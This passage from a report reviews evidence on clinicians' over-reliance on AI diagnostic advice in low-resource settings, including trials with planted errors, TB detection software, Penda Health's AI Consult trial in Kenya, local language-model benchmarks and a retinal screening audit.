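At the health workers' rates, that requires a tool that is wrong more than about 27% of the time. This calculation assumes that anyone who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing, and that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If following wrong advice could kill a patient while rejecting correct advice leads only to an extra test, checking is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

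Asking staff whether they trust the tool cannot replace these measurements. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than their trust in right advice on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong advice.

Clinicians sometimes agree with wrong advice when they would have made the same mistake alone, which isn't over-reliance in the strict sense. To identify over-reliance, a clinic can record each clinician's judgement before and after they see the advice, then count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one and a wrong answer to a right one.

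### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

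Three physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the answers. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

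These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still had sound advice in three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among those who read a flawed recommendation.

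The 20 hours of training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports that structured AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier randomised trial. Training may well help people benefit more from a model while leaving them poorly protected when it is wrong.

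The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because every participant had access to ChatGPT. KAUST mistakenly describes the comparison group as unassisted. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

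Written cases also differ from a clinic in ways that could have made the measured loss larger or smaller. The physicians could not examine the patient, and an examination might have exposed some errors. But they had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and no patients waiting. Errors in half of the cases may also have made some physicians suspicious, whereas a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases gives people little reason to look closely. At that error rate, the same 28-point loss on each flawed case would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, which a clinic could easily miss.

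*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying the model. Researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell apart notes by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, and the overall pattern of the notes would barely have changed if doctors had adopted a wrong assessment for one patient in 50.

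### A reminder and a colour signal

Researchers in Pakistan have designed a second trial to test a remedy. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to recruit 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training on language models. Participants judge six written cases, and the ChatGPT recommendations contain deliberate errors in three. Everyone sees the same recommendations, but one group also sees two cues. At the top of the panel is a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Beside each recommendation is a colour, based on how confident three models are that it is correct:

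- red if their average confidence is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it is higher but below 100%;
- green only if all three are 100% confident.

The registry entry lists the trial as not yet enrolling, so it offers no evidence yet that the cues work. The trial also tests both cues together, so it cannot show whether the reminder, which is cheap, would be enough by itself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples, and warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. This gives some reason to think that a warning helps by itself.

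The colour signal can mislead clinicians if its three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all make the same error. GPT-5.1 also belongs to the same family as the model that gives the advice. If the models were all trained on similar texts, they may all fail to account for a drug being out of stock in rural Sindh, or for a fever there having a different likely cause from one in Boston. They would then assign high confidence to the same wrong answer.

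The table shows what this could do in a made-up example. A model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The signal turns red for 80% of the errors that the models do not share, for none of the errors they do share, and for 10% of the right answers. Without a signal, staff would follow 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. With it, they become careful when it is red and follow only 20% of those wrong recommendations, but they relax when it is not red and follow 90% of the other wrong ones.

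| | No errors shared | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations marked red | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations not marked red | 20 | 60 |
| Share of advice not marked red that is wrong | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff follow | 34 | 62 |

The signal nearly halves the number of wrong recommendations that staff follow if the models share no errors. But it has no benefit if they share half their errors, because the false reassurance cancels out the warnings.

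The planned trial is likely to be close to the favourable column because researchers insert its errors on purpose. The models would not naturally make these mistakes, and even the model that wrote the original advice could probably spot many of them. In a clinic, the errors that reach staff are the model's own. Before relying on such a signal, a programme should collect real errors from its own patients and check how many the signal marks red.

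The accuracy figure in the reminder should also come from local testing. A model that scores 90% on exam-style questions may do worse on a clinical officer's brief notes, so showing the 90% figure could lead clinicians to trust the model too much.

### Community health workers and AI explanations

Most community health workers have far less training than the physicians in these trials. Many developers hope that explanations will help such users judge when software is wrong. *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, India. The women photographed a yellow-painted doll with a mock app for newborn jaundice. The app displayed a diagnosis and a picture with coloured areas meant to show what had led to the diagnosis.

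All the participants struggled with the explanations. They generally thought the coloured areas showed which parts of the baby had jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. When an explanation contradicted their understanding, they doubted themselves instead of the app. One said that "a machine can never be wrong", and several compared the app to a thermometer. They still wanted explanations, which increased their trust in the app. The study did not measure how often they would follow a wrong diagnosis, but a clinic that uses CAD should be wary of assuming that its coloured maps make staff more critical.

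Colours can also mislead. The researchers' local partners warned that red means danger in Indian public health messages, so the team removed it from the pictures. In the planned Pakistani trial, red means that the model's advice is doubtful. Kenyan clinical officers, however, see a red alert when a language model flags their own decision as doubtful. A clinic that uses both tools would need to change one colour scheme.

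The tone of the advice can matter more than the explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their mock answers in four voices with the same medical content. One stated the advice neutrally, one said what most health workers in the area do, one told a friendly story about a fellow health worker, and one cited the health department. Across clear and contested questions, participants followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers in the storytelling voice but only two of the 25 in the department's voice. They still followed about 90% of the right answers in the department's voice.

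Yet when participants chose which version they liked better, they picked the friendly voice in 53 of 61 comparisons and the department's voice in only 11. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would have picked the version that led people to accept almost any error.

The numbers are small, and it is unclear how long the official voice's advantage would last. Participants said its formal style made them stop and compare the answer with their training, but this effect could fade after a few hundred messages. Presenting a model's answers as government guidelines would also be misleading unless the department has approved them. A safer conclusion is that chatbots should not quote invented friendly colleagues.

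The Lagos workers show why over-reliance is hard to address in less trained staff. Munnee and colleagues had 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers answer 15 common patient questions, first without a language model and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians who did not know which answers were written with ChatGPT rated those answers higher, and the extension workers improved most. The typical completeness rating of their answers rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. But the extension workers were also the least likely to say that they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, with a median of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for doctors and nurses. Simply telling them to be more sceptical could reduce the benefit they get from it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from ChatGPT, because everyone had already answered each question once without it.

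### Doctors who reject good advice

In *CheXaid* (Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020), 13 South African doctors, mostly generalists, looked for tuberculosis in X-rays and clinical data from patients with HIV. Their accuracy was 60% without diagnostic software and 65% with it, while the software alone reached 79%. The doctors seem to have relied too little on the software.

Accuracy is a poor summary here because it treats missed cases and false alarms as equal. Out of 100 patients like these, about 41 have tuberculosis. Doctors working alone would find 29 of them and wrongly diagnose tuberculosis in 28 other people. With the software, they would find 30 and wrongly diagnose 23. The software alone would find 27 and wrongly diagnose eight. If doctors using the software followed it every time, they would wrongly diagnose 15 fewer people but miss three more with tuberculosis, which is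 often fatal in patients with HIV.

The doctors' caution would also have been more justified at another hospital. The researchers had trained and tested the software on patients from the same two groups. When they trained it on one group and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to 60–67%, about the same as the doctors'. How much staff should trust a tool depends on how well it works on their own patients, so staff training courses should include local results.

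This study is the closest available test of non-specialists reading X-rays with and without software, but all the participants were physicians. The clinical officers who read most X-rays in Zambia might gain more from the software, since they start with less skill, or might follow more of its errors.

### Loss of skill

Staff who rely on software for years may become worse at working without it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees may stop practising drawing up their own list of possible diagnoses, but the evidence for this is largely opinion pieces and surveys. There is still no field evidence from low-resource clinics, so nobody knows whether clinical officers would lose skill, or how quickly.

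Some staff expect AI to improve their skills rather than weaken them. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh hoped that an app with explanations would teach them about jaundice. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, a set of interviews from the screening programme in Manila, one staff member called CAD "very didactic" for people with little experience of tuberculosis. An officer who never learned to read X-rays has little skill to lose and might gain some. The risk is probably greater for new staff who would otherwise have learned from a senior colleague.

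A clinic can check at little cost whether its staff are getting worse at reading X-rays on their own. Each year, staff could read similar X-rays without the software, and a supervisor could compare their results with the previous year's. A clinic that has not yet installed the software should do the first round before installing it, because it can't measure the starting point later. The exercise also prepares staff for days when the software is down.

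### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for clinicians to write down their own judgement before they see the software's. Studies often use this order. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, for example, six intensive-care doctors recorded their reading of each X-ray, looked at the AI's heatmap and then gave a final answer. But the study did not compare this order with showing the AI's result first, so it did not test the safeguard. A consultation checker already works in this order because it comments on a diagnosis the officer has written. For X-rays and retinal photographs, the clinician has to read every image before seeing the result, which could be too slow on a busy day.

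A separate judgement is valuable mainly because it can reveal disagreement. Staff in Manila said they examined a patient more thoroughly when their own view differed from the CAD result, although nobody measured whether this led to better decisions. The clinic also needs a rule for what to do when the two disagree. The table uses the earlier example of a clinic where 228 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis and the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It adds a clinician with 70% sensitivity and 60% specificity, who reads every X-ray without knowing the software's score.

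| Who gets an Xpert test | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the software flags | 437 | 205 | 23 |
| Anyone the software or the clinician flags | 669 | 221 | 7 |
| Only people both of them flag | 237 | 144 | 84 |

Testing everyone whom either the software or the clinician flags finds 16 more people and takes about 15 tests for each of them, which most programmes would readily accept. These figures assume that the software and the clinician make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to miss the faintest disease, so the second rule would gain less and the third would lose less. If the clinician just copies the software, all three rows are identical.

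Letting clinicians cancel the software's referrals is risky. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes a programme in Vietnam in which district physicians and CAD read the same X-rays in parallel. The researchers suggest that these physicians might have benefited more from a "CAD-first" model, in which they would read only the X-rays CAD had flagged. This saves reading time, but if the physicians can then cancel referrals, the model works like the arrangement in the last row of the table. A clinic could adopt the CAD-first model but still send every flagged patient for Xpert, and have the physician read the X-ray to look for other diseases.

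Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether staff are catching errors. A supervisor mixes old cases with known answers into training sessions, giving right advice on some and wrong advice on others. The test cases should never involve live patients, and staff should learn the correct answers afterwards. If staff follow wrong advice about half the time, a clinic needs roughly 96 judgements of wrong advice to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. Four staff could provide these in 12 weeks if each judged two cases with wrong advice a week, along with a similar number with right advice.

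Researchers have often used planted errors to measure over-reliance, but there is less reason to think that planted errors correct it. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, more than half of the advice was wrong, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. Their trust still fell by only about half a point on the seven-point scale over 21 cases, and only in one of the two sets of cases.

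A remote second reader can provide the skill that a clinic lacks. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026) photographed 243 X-ray films with a tablet at a hospital in Eldoret, Kenya, and uploaded the pictures for specialists in Kenya and the United States. All the readers could interpret 240 of them. But the specialists often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.59 for whether an X-ray was normal and only 0.31 for cavities, so a clinic can't assume that the second reader is right.

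Specialists are also too scarce to review every case. In the example above, the software and the clinician would disagree about 432 of every 1,000 patients, and a radiologist who read 100 X-rays a day would need more than four days to get through them. For tuberculosis, it is usually better to send these patients straight for an Xpert test. Remote readers are more useful for retinal photographs and difficult consultations, where no cheap test can give the answer. They should give their opinion before they see the software's, or they may follow the same wrong advice.

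The remote reader does not have to be a doctor. *ASHABot* (2024), a chatbot for community health workers in India, uses nurse-midwives as human back-up. None of these studies compared patients' outcomes with and without a remote reader, and no trial in low-resource clinics has tested having clinicians judge first or setting rules for disagreements. A randomised trial of the reminder and colour signal is planned among physicians in Pakistan, but it will use written cases.

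## Measuring the effect on patients: the Kenyan language model trial

Patients may be no better off even if a tool gives good advice and staff use it carefully, so researchers have to compare patients treated with and without it. For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, whose clinical officers together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' electronic notes during the visit. Researchers have examined the tool in a safety review of its first version, a study of nearly 40,000 visits and a randomised trial.

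### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only after the officer pressed a button and chose a type. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that officers used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Use rose over those months, but in 62% of the consultations the researchers reviewed, the officer did not change the notes in response to the advice.

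The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever an officer finishes typing in the field for the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

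- green, a tick that means the model has no concerns;
- yellow, a bell that the officer can open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can still leave the plan as it is after a red alert.

Penda adapted the model to its clinics by writing a prompt, a set of instructions sent with every request, rather than by training it on Kenyan data. The prompt describes the clinics and local diseases, summarises Kenyan guidelines, and gives examples of problems that should trigger each colour of alert, such as red for missing vital signs. Penda made the rules for patient histories more lenient after early alerts required more detail than officers could realistically record, and it stopped the model from recommending tests the clinics did not have.

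Penda also needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.

### Fewer errors in the notes

For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave half of the officers at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The tool also ran silently for the other officers, so researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

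The table covers visits from March 2025, after a one-month introduction. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
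| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, but physicians still found errors in about half of the treatment plans. Some of these errors were matters of opinion, since agreement between two physicians who reviewed the same visit was low on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

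The physicians also judged only what officers had written down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who asked about a symptom but did not record the answer would look careless, so better record-keeping could explain part of the improvement, especially for history and examination. Record-keeping is a less convincing explanation for the reduction in treatment errors, because officers in both groups recorded their prescriptions.

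Giving officers the tool achieved little on its own. During the introductory month, officers with the tool made 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors and 4.3% fewer treatment errors, but both differences could have been due to chance. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. It appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

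Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and revised its prompt during the first month. Unresolved alerts are also an imperfect target, because an officer can clear one either by changing the treatment or by adding a missing sentence to the notes.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which adds more than an hour a day for an officer who sees 20 patients.

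Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and its staff helped analyse the results, which made a more independent trial especially valuable.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could apply that knowledge to the next patient. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although it had given Penda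 computing credits and technical help with the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

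| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure with AI Consult was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients, though a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

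Independent reviewers did not attribute any admission or death to the tool. There were too few of these events to exclude a rare harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Officers without the tool did better in the raw percentages, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. Adjustment reversed the direction, probably largely because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker, the tool would look worse in the raw totals because of failures that had more to do with the clinic.

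In this made-up example, failures are 20% lower with the tool at both clinics but higher with it overall.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,600 (1.25%) |
| Both clinics | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |

Half of the patients treated with the tool attended the clinic where failures were common, compared with a fifth of those treated without it. To account for this, the researchers let the failure rate in their model vary by clinic. They also let it vary by officer, so a few officers with unusually many failures have less influence on the result.

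The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is fragile because the trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. That gives the statistical model little data for identifying officers with unusual failure rates. The researchers also report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this provides less support than the count suggests because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

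### How many patients a clear answer would take

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few changes to routine care halve the failure rate. An approximate formula for the total number of patients a trial needs is

N = 26.1 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 26.1 reflects the trial's own assumptions: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a 10% loss of patients, and a 50% increase in sample size because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

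| Failures per 1,000 patients, without and with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 20 and 10, the effect the trial was designed to detect | 7,700 (the researchers planned for 9,000) |
| 20 and 15, close to the trial's adjusted estimate | 36,000 |
| 20 and 17.4, a 13% reduction | 142,000 |

In the last row, failures fall by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. Even this assumption is optimistic, because some patients fail to recover despite correct treatment. A trial of fewer than 10,000 patients therefore had little chance of confirming a benefit of that size. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave a similar figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

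Some benefit may also have spread to the comparison group. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended in the same network, so some officers in the comparison group had probably already used the tool for weeks. Officers in the earlier study seemed to learn from it, because the share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access during the trial.

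Treatment failure within 14 days is a crude measure of the quality of care. In NPR's report, a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert showed that his heart rate was raised. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

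Most patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients may also be satisfied with poor treatment. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of those given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. If a tool leads officers to withhold unnecessary antibiotics, more patients could therefore return to a clinic, and the tool could appear to cause treatment failures.

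### Better notes, but little change in care

The panel of family physicians also reviewed notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Given the confidence intervals, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

More specific checks did not show the same improvement.

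| Measure | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever given correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 42% | 46% |
| Patients given antimalarials who had a malaria test | 87% | 79% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Newly diagnosed patients who started blood pressure treatment | 17% | 24% |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test | 5.1% | 5.8% |
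| Eligible children referred to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, and some groups were very small. Only 59 patients received antimalarials, for example. The large gaps in care remained even when officers had the tool, with nearly 95% of their patients at risk of diabetes going untested.

Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the $0.04 excludes integration, training and support. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The median visit took 11 minutes in both, so the extra time seen in the 2025 study may be avoidable.

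*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between notes and care at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers received feedback from a language model. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

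This makes the improvement in the Kenyan notes weaker evidence of better care. Someone reading the notes can't tell whether a clinician made a better decision or just described the same decision better. A clinic that wants to know whether a language model helps should therefore have someone re-examine some patients or repeat key tests.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4% (91.8% combined), and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers who received the advice followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

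| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice, although they were more likely to reject unsafe advice outright. The Pakistani trial of planted errors showed that flawed advice can worsen physicians' answers to written cases. But in the Kenyan clinics, unsafe advice was rare, and far less common than good advice that officers did not fully use.

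The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Officers had partly followed the advice in 487 of these, not followed it in 214 and fully followed it in 15, so the 71.6% is not the rate at which they ignored good advice. The panel approved of 180 decisions to follow advice in full, which is also the number of times officers fully followed safe advice. The panel seems to have treated most departures from safe advice as unjustified, even when the officer accepted some of the advice.

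The counts do not show why officers departed from the advice. An alert might recommend a test, a different drug and a referral when the patient could afford only the drug. The officer may also have noticed something during the examination that was not in the notes. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. The panel's ratings also do not distinguish advice that was necessary from advice that was only safe.

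Most ignored alerts probably did not cause a treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, a fifth of visits with the tool still ended with a red alert, while about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. But ignoring or missing an alert can occasionally have very serious consequences. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first weeks of the 2025 study, after the tool had recommended oxygen and a further breathing check. The alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, so the officer may never have seen them.

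A review of red alerts also leaves out errors the model missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits, whether the final alert was red or green. Officers should therefore not treat a green alert as approval of their plan.

### Harmful advice from the earlier version

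The safety study by Agweyu and colleagues covers the version with the button. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers had asked for comprehensive feedback. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, most often about medicines. The safety concern was major in 37 of these cases. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Officers reduced an existing risk to the patient in only 22% of the cases where the model's advice could have helped. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

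That comparison may exaggerate how readily officers accepted bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most involved the model endorsing or failing to correct a mistake already in the officer's notes. Leaving the notes unchanged in those cases would count as following harmful advice, whereas leaving them unchanged after helpful advice would count as ignoring it. Since 62% of officers left their notes unchanged, this could account for much of the difference between 58% and 22%.

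Some of the model's mistakes came from a lack of information about local practice. It read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also recommended tests the clinics could not do and drugs missing from local lists. The prompt for the first version did not include Kenyan guidelines, so the second version should make fewer such mistakes. Comparing the 7.8% for the first version with the 4.2% for red alerts in the trial cannot show whether it does, because the first figure covers all kinds of feedback and the second covers only the most urgent.

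The estimated rate of harmful responses also depends on who judges them. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 99 of the first version's responses and found none harmful. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the same standard, an audit of that size would find none only about three times in 10,000. Penda's staff must have applied a more lenient standard or reviewed easier cases.

### Tests on Rwandan and Kenyan questions

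Before using a language model with patients, a programme can test it on questions from local health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in Rwanda, where 101 community health workers recorded 5,609 usable questions in Kinyarwanda, many about malaria and the care of mothers and newborns. Experts compared five models' answers to a sample of the questions with those of local doctors and nurses. The best models scored about 4.5 out of 5 across 11 criteria, including safety and understanding of local conditions. One of them, Gemini-2, scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on average.

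Four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average when the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, and they still scored above the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda even though it is a specialised medical model. A programme that works in a local language should therefore test the model in that language, even if the model was trained for medicine.

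*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The models scored between 4.25 and 4.72 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the doctors scored 2.86. The gap was smaller for attention to local culture and resources, where the doctors scored 4.33 and the best model 4.86. All the questions and answers were in English, although many consultations in Kenya take place in Swahili or another language.

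The doctors and the models had different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to advise a nurse as they would at work, but told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya. The doctors' typical answer was 100 words long, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to about 1,000 words. A short answer loses marks for leaving things out, even if the nurse already knows them. Raters may also have recognised the models' answers by their length. The raters often disagreed, and more than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the models' higher scores as proof that they would do better in practice.

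Both tests also gave the models tidier information than they would get in a clinic. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 original Rwandan questions, for reasons such as missing important details. Penda's clinics can't turn away patients whose notes are incomplete. In the safety study, 23% of the officers' initial notes were inadequate or needed significant improvement, and although a model can point out missing information, it can't examine the patient to get it.

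### One model version and one urban network

The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with one prompt. Agweyu and colleagues describe the result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to reason better. A newer model could catch some of the errors that were given a green tick. It would help less with the red alerts, where most of the advice was already safe and officers followed a fifth of it in full. Getting officers to follow more of the advice probably depends more on coaching, clearer advice and whether the clinic has the recommended drug or test.

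Penda is also unusual among clinics in the region because it is a private urban network with electronic records, laboratories, regular clinical audits and years of experience with automated reminders. The researchers suggest that a tool like AI Consult might help more in clinics with lower standards of care, where officers make more mistakes that it could prevent. But those clinics may also have slow internet, paper records and drug shortages, which would make the advice harder to deliver and follow. A rural public clinic should run its own comparison before assuming that it will match Penda's reduction in errors or its reassuring safety record.

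## Monitoring accuracy when few experts can check

A local validation or a trial measures a tool's accuracy at one time. To detect a later fall in accuracy, a programme has to keep comparing some of the tool's results with a reference standard. It can make only a few of these comparisons, so it has to choose carefully which patients to check.

### The audit at Aravind

Google's retinal software has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, through Aravind Eye Hospitals. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports an audit of about 1% of the images. About once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023, the auditors drew random samples of images from 45 hospitals, vision centres and diabetes clinics. The samples included one photograph per patient, 4,537 in all, and three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each one.

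The software's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. It referred all 146 people with severe disease, including four whose disease it graded as moderate, a grade that still leads to a referral. It probably rejected about a dozen of the 146 people's photographs as ungradable, which also leads to a referral, because the published percentages fit about 133 cases better than 146.

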